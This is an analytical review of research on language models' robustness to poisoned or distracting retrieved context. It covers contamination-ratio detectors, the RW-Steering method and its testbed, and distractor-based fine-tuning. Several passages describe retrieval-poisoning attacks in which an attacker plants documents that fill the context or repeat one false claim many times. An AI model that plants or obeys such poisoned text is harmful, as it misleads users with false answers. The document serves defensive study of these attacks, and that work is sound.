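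Agreement can also be a warning sign. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags a set of documents when the same influential words recur across several of them. In its tests, the attacker writes five documents per question and the system retrieves five, so the planted text can fill the entire context. The detector raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean retrievals, and on 39% of a set of 17 questions for which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Agreement is good evidence of truth when one passage in ten is malicious but not when all five could be, so a system that relies on it needs a rough estimate of the ratio.

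*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of judgment. It groups fifty retrieved documents into clusters and keeps the largest cluster. A language model can then check each remaining document separately against the answer it would give without documents, which helps when many passages repeat the same false claim. However, this check can also remove good evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, accuracy under attack was still 16 points lower than without an attack, which Bin Munir and colleagues attribute to overfiltering.

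### A theorem linking training and test ratios

*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves a rare result that relates the contamination ratio in training to the ratio at test time. Its prompts contain labeled examples instead of documents, and the model has to infer the labeling rule. Some examples are outliers, which carry an extra pattern and an unreliable label. The proof covers a one-layer version of Mamba, an architecture with a gate that controls how much each example contributes.

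For a training prompt of length L with outlier share p, and a test prompt of length L′ with outlier share α, one of the conditions for low error is

α < min(1, pL/L′)

When the second term is the smaller one, this means αL′ < pL, which limits the number of outliers in the test prompt to fewer than the training prompts had on average. A model trained on prompts of twenty examples with 60% outliers saw twelve outliers per prompt on average, so the guarantee covers test prompts of twenty examples with just under 60% outliers, or fifteen examples with just under 80%. In simulations, the model exceeded this guarantee, keeping its error below 1% with up to nearly 80% outliers in prompts of twenty.

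Li and colleagues also analyzed the same model without the gate, which is a simplified transformer. Its guarantee covers outlier fractions only up to one half, and its error was high at larger fractions. The gated model can handle larger fractions because outliers carry a pattern that it learns to suppress one example at a time. This suppression depends on each example's content, so outliers at test must share enough of the patterns that appeared in training. The gate's advantage was smaller on real text. When three-layer versions were trained with 25% outliers and tested with 75%, their accuracy at classifying movie-review sentiment was 73.9% with the gate and 70.0% without it.

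### What a fixed detector leaves behind

Content-based judgment is rarely perfect. Suppose a detector misses 10% of bad segments and discards 5% of good ones, and these error rates are the same at every ratio. The expected share of bad segments among those it keeps is roughly

r′ = 0.10r / [0.10r + 0.95(1 − r)]

For prompts of twenty segments, this gives:

| Bad segments before filtering | Expected bad segments left | Expected good segments left | Bad share after filtering | Chance that at least one bad segment is left |
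|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 0.1 | 18.05 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 5 (25%) | 0.5 | 14.25 | 3.4% | 41% |
| 10 (50%) | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 65% |
| 15 (75%) | 1.5 | 4.75 | 24% | 79% |
| 19 (95%) | 1.9 | 0.95 | 67% | 86% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the answering model receives very different prompts. At r = 95%, filtering still leaves about two bad segments for each good one. So a behavior curve can slope downward even if the ability to recognize bad segments transfers perfectly to new ratios.

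The last column matters most for models that lose much of their quality to a single bad segment, as Llama-3.2 did in the sweep from 0% to 95%. Wang and colleagues raise this as an objection to filtering, since the few segments that get through can do disproportionate harm. The filter is still worth having because it divides the odds that a segment is bad by 9.5 at every ratio. A majority vote after filtering would therefore work on average up to r ≈ 90%, while a vote alone works only up to 50%. That estimate assumes the filter's misses are independent, but an attacker who finds one wording that escapes the detector can reuse it in every planted passage.

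### A threshold learned at one ratio

The example keeps the detector's error rates fixed, but the best trade-off between its two errors depends on the ratio. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a segment, meaning how many times more often its features occur in bad segments than in good ones. Bayes' rule gives

odds that the segment is bad = L × r/(1 − r)

Suppose a segment's text is three times as likely to appear in a bad segment as in a good one (L = 3). At a contamination ratio of r = 40%, the odds that it is bad are 3 × 2/3 = 2, a 67% chance. The same text has a 14% chance of being bad at r = 5% and a 98% chance at r = 95%. A detector that discards any segment more likely bad than good should therefore set its cutoff at L = 1.5 when r = 40%, L = 19 when r = 5% and L ≈ 0.05 when r = 95%. A cutoff learned at 40% discards too many segments when contamination is rare and keeps too many when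 it is common. Only segments with L close to zero or extremely large, whose content is nearly conclusive by itself, avoid this problem.

If both ratios are known, it is easy to correct the detector's odds by dividing them by the training value of r/(1 − r) and multiplying by the new one. This corrects the probability that a segment is bad, but it doesn't necessarily improve the answer. At r = 95%, discarding every segment classifies 95% of them correctly but leaves the model with no evidence. Losing the only good segment harms the answer far more than losing one of nineteen, so the cutoff for discarding a segment should also depend on how many good segments remain.

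Usually the new ratio is unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it without labels. They consider a pneumonia detector whose share of positive predictions jumps from 0.1% to 5% during the winter. Their method compares the new rate of positive predictions with the detector's known error rates. For the filter above, the share of segments it flags is

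f = 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r), so r = (f − 0.05)/0.85

If it flags 13.5% of segments, the estimated ratio is 10%.

The method assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of good and bad segments can change but each kind still looks the same as it did in training. A new kind of bad segment would violate this assumption, and so would an attacker who rewrites the planted text. The training data must also include both good and bad segments, and the detector must be able to tell them apart at least partly.

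The small number of segments in a prompt is also a problem, because Lipton and colleagues' estimates become accurate only with many unlabeled examples. If two of a prompt's twenty segments are bad, the estimate of r has a standard error of about six percentage points around a true value of 10%. Pooling thousands of prompts removes most of that noise but yields only their average ratio. If half the prompts are clean and half are 20% bad, the pooled estimate is 10%, which is wrong for every prompt. Not knowing the ratio makes simpler problems harder too. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a result by Luo and Gao that establishes how much worse a confidence interval for one quantity must be when the contamination proportion is unknown.

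Unlike a detector that examines segments individually, a language model reads the whole prompt, so it could estimate r before deciding what to trust. Mixed-ratio training rewards estimating r because the best cutoff changes from prompt to prompt. Fixed-ratio training gives the model no reason to learn to do this, since the same cutoff works for every training example.

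## A fine-tuning method tested from 0% to 95% contamination

Wang and colleagues, who measured how untuned models behave at different contamination ratios, also tested how fine-tuning changes that behavior. Small models fine-tuned on one fixed mixture of good and bad segments did worse across twenty other mixtures, sometimes scoring below the untuned models. A second method, RW-Steering, kept answer quality almost constant from 0% to 95% contamination.

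This tests ratio shift directly, but the number of segments and the prompt format seem to have changed along with the ratio, which weakens the evidence. The few long-prompt answers in the paper also suggest that the models may have relied on quirks of the dataset.

### The Poisoned Context Testbed

The testbed contains 7,607 questions and 45,385 segments. To build it, Wang and colleagues started with existing collections of false, hateful or private text and had GPT-4o write questions to go with them.

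| Bad content | Origin | Questions | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | CounterFact, a set of deliberately altered facts | 3,398 | 16,990 |
| Fake news | LIAR, a set of fact-checked political statements, plus advertisements for invented companies | 1,964 | 9,820 |
| Private data | Census records with invented names | 1,470 | 14,700 |
| Hate speech | ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments | 775 | 3,875 |

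For each false claim, GPT-4o also supplied a reference answer, three helpful segments and two bad segments that restate the claim. In one item, the false claim is that D'Qwell Jackson, an American football player, is a goaltender, and the question is what position he plays. Both bad segments call him a goaltender in slightly different words, and one of the helpful segments identifies him as a linebacker. So when two of the five segments are bad, they repeat a single error, which is probably easier to handle than two unrelated errors.

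In the private data, each question comes with ten facts about one person. The testbed treats seven of them as private, including age, sex and weekly working hours, and others, such as education and type of employer, as public. If the question asks for a private fact, the reference answer is "I don't know". The private facts are the bad segments here, but they are true and relevant, so the model has to learn which facts it may repeat, which an untuned model has no way to know. The published examples include all ten facts, which makes r = 70%, although the paper describes the fixed mixture as two bad segments in five throughout.

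### How GPT-4o scores the answers

GPT-4o rates every answer's consistency and cleanliness from 1 to 5. A cleanliness rating of 5 means the answer has no trace of the bad segments, and 1 means it repeats them all. An answer loses no points for mentioning a false claim in order to reject it.

The published scores go up to 100 and none is below 20, which suggests that each rating point is worth 20. If so, a score of 76 corresponds to an average rating of 3.8.

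A vague or wrong answer can get full marks for cleanliness as long as it avoids the bad content. With no documents, Qwen2 scored 83.3 for cleanliness on the fake-news questions but only 46.1 for consistency. Because response quality averages the two, a model can raise its quality score a lot without getting more answers right.

### The training recipes

Wang and colleagues compare several ways to make a model resist bad segments:

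- **Self-aligned fine-tuning.** The model first answers from the good segments alone. It then trains to give the same answer when the prompt also contains bad segments.
- **Human-aligned fine-tuning.** The model trains on the reference answers instead of its own. Despite the name, GPT-4o wrote these answers, and three researchers checked a sample of 100 examples per category.
- **Awareness training.** The model first learns to label each segment as appropriate or inappropriate, then goes through one of the two kinds of fine-tuning above.
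- **Context filtering.** The model labels the segments, a simple rule deletes those it flags, and the model answers from the rest.

RW-Steering puts the labeling and the answer into a single output. The model first lists the numbers of the segments it considers reliable, then answers on the basis of that list. For the Pink Floyd prompt, the training target would list segments 1, 2 and 5 and then name *The Dark Side of the Moon*. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the list followed by the answer, training minimizes

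L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Since the answer comes after the list, the model learns to predict the answer from both the prompt and the list. In awareness training, the answer isn't conditioned on the labels, because the two are separate outputs. Unlike filtering, RW-Steering deletes nothing, so the model could still use a good segment that it left off the list.

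One weakness is that the list is always correct during training, but the model has to write its own when it is used. The second stage of RW-Steering is meant to help when the model's list is wrong. It adds examples with at most K = 3 bad segments, at varied positions in prompts of varied length. Wang and colleagues chose low contamination because their Rescorla–Wagner account predicts that the first few bad segments do the most harm.

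### Results with two bad segments in five

The first comparison uses the fixed mixture. The table shows Qwen2's average of consistency and cleanliness for each kind of bad content.

| Qwen2-1.5B | Fake news | Private data | Factual errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 57.0 | 48.3 | 29.6 | 83.4 |
| Untuned, no documents | 64.7 | 49.3 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Context filtering | 59.7 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
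| Self-aligned | 77.2 | 69.0 | 88.8 | 88.3 |
| Human-aligned | 76.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Awareness, then self-aligned | 75.3 | 76.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Awareness, then human-aligned | 73.5 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| RW-Steering | 77.5 | 98.4 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

Plain fine-tuning does about as well as RW-Steering here. On fake news, RW-Steering is within one point of self-aligned fine-tuning for all four models. The main exception is private data, where self-aligned fine-tuning does much worse. This makes sense because a model can't learn a new privacy rule from its own answers.

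Awareness training lowered Qwen2's score in seven of eight cases, compared with the same fine-tuning without the labeling stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize bad content and still use it. This is plausible, but they do not report how accurately the models labeled segments, so poor labeling could also explain part of the result.

They also tried adding a warning to the prompt that the retrieved text might contain inappropriate content. The warning barely changed Qwen2's scores, but it raised Llama-3.2's average on factual errors from 49.2 to 61.6, so some of the benefit of training may come from making clear what the task requires.

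Human raters saw smaller gains than GPT-4o did. The paper includes human ratings for one model, Gemma-2, on fake news:

| Gemma-2-2B, fake news, r = 40% | GPT-4o's ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| Untuned, no documents | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Self-aligned | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| RW-Steering | 79.7 | 75.2 |

RW-Steering beats the untuned model by about 18 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 8 in the human ratings. Almost all of the disagreement is about cleanliness, where the human raters gave the untuned model 70.0 and GPT-4o gave it 55.3. Wang and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as generally aligned, which is fair for consistency, but the difference in cleanliness matters for the size of the headline results. If GPT-4o is equally strict with the untuned model in the sweep, the gains reported there are also too large.

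### Results from 0% to 95%

Wang and colleagues report "significant performance degradation" in the twenty-segment sweep for models trained on a specific contamination ratio, which sometimes performed worse than the untuned models. They show this for Qwen2, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2 as curves, without a table of scores.

Training on a mix of contamination ratios recovered much of the lost quality and made quality more stable. The training data had an equal number of examples at every ratio from 0% to 95%, in steps of 5%, and the other settings stayed the same.

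Wang and colleagues also report that models trained on only a limited set of ratios still failed to generalize across the full range. This is the most direct evidence on unseen ratios, but they do not specify which ratios the limited training included, how large the failures were, or whether they occurred between the training ratios or beyond them.

RW-Steering and context filtering have full tables:

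| Model and method | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | Mean of all 20 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, filtering | 74.9 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2, RW-Steering | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Phi-2, filtering | 72.6 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 71.7 |
| Phi-2, RW-Steering | 75.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2, filtering | 73.8 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
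| Llama-3.2, RW-Steering | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 75.3 |

Without tuning, the means are 55.8 for Qwen2, 62.2 for Phi-2 and 67.6 for Llama-3.2. With RW-Steering, Qwen2 stays between 74.1 and 78.2 at every ratio, and the other two models are about as steady. "Flat" describes the curve better than the paper's word, "reversed".

Filtering does much better than the Qwen2 results alone suggest. For Qwen2, it adds more than 10 points at 5%, 10% and 15% contamination but very little at 20% and 25%. For Phi-2 and Llama-3.2, it helps at nearly every ratio, and on average it comes within 5 points of RW-Steering for Phi-2 and within 3 for Llama-3.2. It scores slightly higher than RW-Steering for Phi-2 at 95% and for Llama-3.2 at 65% and 80%, although the paper describes RW-Steering as better under all conditions.

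Wang and colleagues expect filtering to make more mistakes when contamination is high. That fits Qwen2 but not Phi-2, whose filtered score is highest at 95%. One possible reason is that many of the bad segments are copies, so the filter's misses are not independent. If nineteen bad segments repeat only two sentences, the filter can remove all nineteen by recognizing both sentences, but it may let about half of them through if it misses one.

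### What the 39.8% measures

The abstract reports that the best fine-tuned model improved response quality by 39.8%. This is a relative gain over the untuned model, averaged across mixtures. Qwen2's mean rises from 55.8 to 76.2, a gain of 20.4 points, or 36.5%. Averaging the relative gains at each ratio gives 37.5%, or 39.2% without the clean prompts. None of these exactly matches the published figure, which probably comes from a slightly different calculation or from additional results.

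The same calculation on the means gives 22.9% for Phi-2 and 11.4% for Llama-3.2. All three models have means between 75 and 77 after training, so the percentage mostly reflects how badly each model did before training. Qwen2 gained most because it started lowest.

### Which ratios each model saw

An experiment can show that resistance carries over to new contamination ratios only if it keeps some ratios out of training, and it is hard to tell whether this one did.

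| Training | Segments per prompt | Ratios in training | Does the sweep test unseen ratios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-ratio | Apparently five | 40% | Yes, but other things change too |
| Mixed-ratio | Twenty, as 5% steps require | Every ratio in the sweep | No |
| RW-Steering, first stage | Twenty in the published template | Not reported | Unclear |
| RW-Steering, second stage | Varied | At most three bad segments, so up to 15% in a prompt of twenty | Unclear |

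Wang and colleagues do not list the ratios used in the first stage of RW-Steering. The flat curve would be impressive evidence of extrapolation if that stage used only one ratio, but the sweep would be an in-distribution test if the stage covered the whole range. They contrast their method with approaches that need "extensive supervision across diverse context mixtures", which makes a single ratio more likely. They also do not describe how they divided the questions between training and testing.

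The mixed-ratio result is encouraging for anyone who can train on every ratio, but it cannot show whether the training carries over to unseen ratios. Wang and colleagues object that this approach may fail in practice because the distribution of real contamination ratios can be skewed. That objection seems too strong because, as with group DRO, a model that does well at every ratio also does well on any mixture of them. The greater risks are a different number of segments, a new kind of bad content, or a model that does well on average but poorly at one ratio.

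For fixed-ratio training, the sweep changed the prompts as well as the contamination ratio. The model trained on prompts with five segments and was tested on prompts with twenty. The published twenty-segment prompts also name a source for every segment, which the published five-segment prompts don't, and they repeat the same few sentences many times. Any of these changes could hurt the performance of a small model trained on one narrow format.

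*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models did 13.9% to 85% worse on longer inputs, even when they could retrieve everything they needed and nothing in the prompt was there to distract them. The effect of length may be small here, because most segments in the testbed are single sentences and twenty of them still make a fairly short prompt. But the same study found that models do better if they first recite the relevant evidence. RW-Steering has the model write down which segments it will use, so part of its advantage could come from that step rather than from recognizing bad content.

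One ratio in the sweep can help separate these explanations. Eight bad segments in twenty gives r = 40%, the same as two in five, so a fixed-ratio model should do well there if the new ratio is the only problem. Wang and colleagues publish one example at 40%, and they class both fixed-ratio versions of Qwen2 as failures on it. The human-aligned version repeats a single wrong sentence over and over. This looks more like a reaction to an unfamiliar prompt than to a new share of bad segments, though one example is weak evidence.

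### What the long prompts contain

The testbed has only five segments for most questions, so prompts with twenty segments need more material. Wang and colleagues say they can expand the data by paraphrasing segments or attaching new source names. In their example at 80% contamination, the question is whether the survival rate for prostate cancer is higher in the United States than in England. Sixteen bad segments alternate between two sentences that make the same false claim, that survival is 82% in the United States and 44% in England. Each copy has a different source.

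So r = 80% here means one falsehood repeated sixteen times. This is a reasonable simulation of an attacker who floods the results with one claim, but not of a search that returns sixteen different errors. Repetition could make the task harder, if the model treats copies as confirmation, or easier, because the model has only one false claim to judge.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) uses a design that could separate these effects. It presents models with a claim and one, three, five or ten identical reports from different invented outlets, or three reports in different words. Another condition adds seven reports about other claims to three identical reports, to match the length of the ten-copy prompt. When the claims were about invented people, the models accepted false and true claims at nearly the same rates, since the reports were the main evidence they had. A similar comparison in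 the testbed would show whether resistance to nineteen copies extends to nineteen different errors.

The source names are a more serious problem, because a model could separate good segments from bad perfectly by reading the names and ignoring the content. In both published long prompts, every good segment is attributed to an institution such as the United Nations, the World Bank or the Food and Drug Administration, and every bad one to a site such as 4chan, Infowars or Telegram. The names are artificial, and one good segment about a congressional district is attributed to the European Medicines Agency. Sorting by name works at every contamination ratio, so it would produce the flat curve that RW-Steering shows. It would not help against false text from a respectable source, or against an attacker who chooses the source name.

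A third possible shortcut comes from the reference answers. The instructions for fake news require the correct answer to "go against the input fakenews", so many references are denials, such as the statement that the Obama administration did not cut funding for gun safety programs. A model that finds the claim in the bad segments and denies it would often match the reference without using the good segments. More copies of the claim would make it easier to find.

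### Two published answers

The sweep examples include two answers from RW-Steering, both by Qwen2, and Wang and colleagues present both as successes. Neither correctly answers its question.

In the 80% example about prostate cancer, the model correctly lists segments 1 to 4 as reliable. These give survival rates of about 99% for cancers diagnosed early in the United States and 84% for England. The model then answers that survival is not higher in the United States, which contradicts the segments it listed. The reference answer says only that the two false percentages are wrong, so it does not answer the question.

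In the 40% example, the question is whether Barack Obama's margin of victory in a congressional district rose or fell between 2008 and 2012. The good segments give margins of 8.2 and 5.6 points, so it fell. The supposedly bad segments agree, so the testbed has mislabeled them. RW-Steering answers that the margin "did not increase or decrease". With filtering, the model answers that it increased from 8.2 to 5.6. The paper counts both of these wrong answers as successes. The self-aligned model contradicts itself but ends with the correct answer, "Decrease", and the paper counts this as a failure.

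RW-Steering's list of reliable segments in this example is even stranger, running 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 and up to 32, although the prompt has only twenty segments. Of the segments that exist, it includes seven of the twelve good ones and five of the eight bad ones, about what random choice would give.

The list also follows a regular pattern, containing the second, fourth and fifth segments of every group of five. A model might learn this from long prompts that repeat a block of three good and two bad segments, which hints that the first stage trained at r = 40%. The pattern also suggests that the model was reproducing a familiar layout here instead of judging the segments.

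Two answers cannot show how often this happens, and the average scores are too high for the model to fail this way every time on both scales. But both answers were chosen to illustrate success, and both are short denials that avoid repeating the bad content. Such answers would score well for cleanliness even if they were wrong. The sweep tables combine cleanliness with consistency, so they do not show how much of the flat curve comes from correct answers.

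### Comparison with answering from no documents

At 95% contamination, only one segment is good. Qwen2 with RW-Steering scores 76.2 at that level, 11.5 points above the 64.7 that the untuned Qwen2 averages on the fake-news questions without documents. This comparison helps check whether the tuned model benefits from the good segment.

This comparison only makes sense if the sweep also uses fake news, which the tables do not specify. It appears to. At r = 40%, the untuned Qwen2 scores 56.4 in the sweep and 57.0 on fake news with five segments, while its scores on the other three kinds are all at least 8 points away. RW-Steering scores 77.2 in the sweep and 77.5 on fake news, compared with 89 or more on the other kinds. The two published long prompts are also political claims like those in the fake-news data.

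If the questions are comparable, some of the gain must be in consistency. Cleanliness cannot exceed 100, so an average of 76.2 requires a consistency score of at least 52.4, compared with 46.1 for the untuned model without documents. However, fine-tuning may also have taught the model the style of the reference answers, including the habit of denying claims. A fairer comparison would give the fine-tuned model no documents, or nineteen bad segments and no good one. The sweep ends at 95% contamination, so it doesn't include the second case. If the score stayed near 76 there, the model could not be getting its answers from good segments.

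The match with fake news also means that the flat curve probably covers only one of the four types of bad content. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe RW-Steering as generalizing across contamination types, positions and ratios, but they trained and tested a separate model for each type. Their results show that the recipe works at the fixed mixture when a model is trained and tested on the same type, but not that a model trained on fake news would resist private data or hate speech.

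### Limits and replication

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset doesn't capture the complexity of the web, that the real frequency of bad content is unknown, and that they tested few models. They report stable performance up to twenty segments and expect that longer or more lopsided prompts may require new tuning. They also write that RW-Steering struggles more with subtle factual errors than with explicit fake news, but in their tables for the fixed mixture, the scores are higher on factual errors (89 to 96) than on fake news (77 to 81).

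All the fine-tuned models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger models could gain less from RW-Steering or learn something different from it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that for models up to this size, adding documents turned correct answers into wrong ones about equally often whether the documents were good or noisy. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% of questions correctly without documents, 12.0% with them, and 12.5% when told it could ignore them. Fine-tuning may therefore be partly teaching models this small to use documents at all, a skill larger models may already have.

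No independent replication of RW-Steering appears to have been published. The later article by Zhang and colleagues proposes research on robustness to small amounts of bad context but reports no new test of the method.

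## Training on one number or difficulty of distractors and testing on another

The RW-Steering sweep changed more than the contamination ratio. A cleaner design trains copies of one model on different amounts of contamination and tests every copy on every amount. The experiments closest to this design vary the number or difficulty of distractors instead of the contamination ratio. On synthetic math problems, training on hard distractors gave the best results in every test, including on problems with no distractors. Results with retrieved passages were less favorable, because training on hard passages helped most when the prompt contained no useful passage.

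### Two experiments from 2024

In RAFT, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions with one useful document and several distractors, and left the useful document out of some examples. The resulting model scored 35.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 4.4% for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on questions and answers alone and given documents only at test. RAFT is meant for a fixed collection of documents that training and test share, so the gain is within one domain.

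Zhang and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of distractors and tested them with different numbers of retrieved documents. Models trained with only the useful document did poorly. The best number of distractors in training was three on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), two on TriviaQA and one on HotpotQA. Models trained with distractors also varied less in performance as the number of test documents changed. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

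The test documents come from a retriever, so this is not a sweep of r. A longer list usually contains more useless documents, but it is also more likely to include the useful one. These two effects could offset each other and produce a flat curve.

Shen and colleagues varied the share of noisy examples, using about 3,000 training questions and 200 test questions per dataset. The table shows results for Vicuna-13B, an older open model, after full fine-tuning. AmbigQA has general-knowledge questions, and MuSiQue has questions that need at least two passages to answer. The score is the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

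| Noisy-example share in training | AmbigQA, useful context | AmbigQA, distracting context | MuSiQue, useful context | MuSiQue, distracting context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 67.6 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 6.2 |
| 0% | 73.0 | 19.0 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 74.4 | 31.6 | 53.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 74.3 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 12.0 |

The model in the 0% row trained only at r = 0%, and the distracting test is at r = 100%, which is the largest possible shift in ratio. Across five models and five datasets, full fine-tuning on useful context alone lowered the score on distracting context in 19 of 25 cases.

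The models in the last two rows were trained on both kinds of prompt, so the test changes only the mix of examples. With a 50% share, Vicuna-13B nearly matches its no-context score on AmbigQA (45.2), which is about the best it can do when the context is useless. On MuSiQue it remains well below its no-context score (19.8).

Shen and colleagues conclude that distracting examples in training do not harm performance on useful context. This seems right for most of their datasets, but MuSiQue is an exception. Raising the share of distracting examples from 20% to 50% lowered the MuSiQue score on useful context in nine of ten runs. The average drop across all ten was 3.2 points. This may be because the larger share leaves fewer examples in which the model practices combining useful passages.

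### Light and hard distractors in math problems

Yang and colleagues measured how distractors affect untuned models on generated math problems, and also tested how models trained at one distractor difficulty perform at others. They fully fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of 2 to 15 reasoning steps. They trained one copy on clean problems, one each on problems with light, medium and hard distractors, and one on a mixture of difficulties.

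Difficulty here means the number of irrelevant statements, with cutoffs that depend on the length of the problem. A two-step problem is light if it has up to two distractors and hard if it has five or more. A problem with 11 to 15 steps is light if it has none and hard if it has three or more. The contamination ratio of a hard problem therefore varies with its length. If each step needs one statement, the ratio is at least 71% in a two-step problem and at least 17% in a fifteen-step one. One published two-step example has 14 distractors and two useful statements, so r = 88%.

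The scores below are the percentages of 2- to 15-step problems with every step correct. For the clean-trained model, Yang and colleagues give only the average over the three difficulties.

| Training data | Clean test | Light test | Medium test | Hard test | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | – | – | – | 35.9 |
| Light | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
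| Hard | 82.3 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 73.2 |

The light-trained model scores 6.6 points lower on the hard test than on the light test, while the hard-trained model scores only 2.1 points lower. The hard-trained model also beats the light-trained model by 11 points on the light test. It matches the clean-trained model on clean problems, although every problem in its own training set had distractors.

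On every test, training on the mixture works better than light training but worse than training on the hard problems alone, even though the mixture covered every test condition. Mixed-ratio training can therefore be less effective than training only on hard problems.

### Why hard training transfers better

One explanation is that a model can solve light problems with an easier rule. Light problems with 11 or more steps contain no distractors, so the model can use every statement and still get the right answer, and shorter ones have at most one or two statements to skip. Hard problems require the model to work out which quantities the answer depends on. That method also works on problems without distractors, whereas the easier rule fails once distractors become common.

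This is plausible, but the grid suggests it accounts for only a small part of the gap. From the clean test to the hard test, the light-trained model keeps 90% of its accuracy and the hard-trained model keeps 93%. The clean-trained model keeps only 44% on average when distractors appear. So a few distractors in training provide most of the resistance, and the light-trained model's main weakness is being 15 points worse on problems with no distractors.

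It is unclear why light training makes a model worse at clean problems, which closely resemble its training data. Hard problems may offer more practice in tracing how quantities depend on each other, but that would not explain why training on clean problems, which lack this extra practice, also does well. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to distractor difficulty but don't test this. They also report one score for each combination of training and test data, with no repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the pattern.

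They call problems of 16 to 22 steps out-of-distribution because the training problems had at most 15 steps. The term refers to reasoning depth, not to the level of distractors.

| Training data | Clean test, 16–22 steps | Light test | Medium test | Hard test | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.1 | – | – | – | 13.2 |
| Light | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
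| Hard | 19.9 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 15.6 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 15.3 |

On these longer problems with distractors, the light-trained model scores 6.9 and the clean-trained model scores 13.2. The gap is even larger on long problems without distractors (7.1 against 17.1), so it mostly reflects the light-trained model's weakness in long chains of reasoning rather than in handling distractors.

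The long problems also contain little contamination. At these lengths, light problems still have no distractors and hard problems start at two, which is about 11% of the statements in a sixteen-step problem. Since the light and clean tests both consist of long problems without distractors, the gap between the hard-trained model's scores on them (22.7 on light and 19.9 on clean) gives a rough idea of the noise.

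The evidence for real ratio shift therefore comes from the first table. The hard-trained model loses no performance when tested with zero distractors, while the light-trained model loses a moderate amount when tested with more distractors than it saw in training. Both results come from a single 1-billion-parameter model and from problems in which the useful statements are always present and every distractor is true.

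### Hard passages in search results

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, ran a similar comparison with retrieved passages. They first needed a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They show a model one passage p that lacks the answer to question q, with instructions to abstain if the answer is missing, and define

distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | q, p)

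A score near 1 means the model is very likely to answer from a useless passage. In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". A generated passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B gives that film as its answer, although the preceding passage names the correct one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

Passages that score above 0.8 count as hard and those below 0.2 as weak. Adding a hard passage beside the correct one lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points across seven models. Accuracy for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard passage and to 80.1% with a weak one. The same passages tended to distract different models, so a training set built with one model may be useful for another.

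Amiraz and colleagues used 800 Natural Questions queries to build three training sets, each with five passages per prompt:

- **Retrieve** uses the top five search results.
- **Rerank** uses the top five after a second model has reordered the results.
- **Hard** uses one useful passage and four highly distracting ones in half the examples, and five highly distracting ones in the other half. The distractors come from search or from a language model that wrote them for the purpose.

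The contamination ratio is therefore 80% or 100% in the Hard set and varies with search quality in the other two. The next table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on new queries from Natural Questions.

| Training set | Retrieve test | Rerank test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Retrieve | 54.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 |
| Rerank | 53.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| Hard | 51.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 |

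Unlike in the math grid, models do best on each kind of test when they were trained on the same kind of passage. Models trained on hard passages score 8.5 points higher on hard passages than models trained on the other two sets, but about 3 points lower on ordinary search results and 5 points lower on reranked ones than models trained on those.

When Amiraz and colleagues combine the three tests in equal parts, Hard training scores highest on Natural Questions, at 49.4% against 47.0% for the next best. It also leads on two of the three question sets from other sources, TriviaQA and WebQA, and is slightly behind on PopQA. For the 8B model, this lead depends entirely on the hard third of the test. On ordinary search results, Hard training scores 0.4 to 3.2 points below the better of the other two training sets on all four question sets. A developer whose search engine returns mostly ordinary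 results would do better to train on those.

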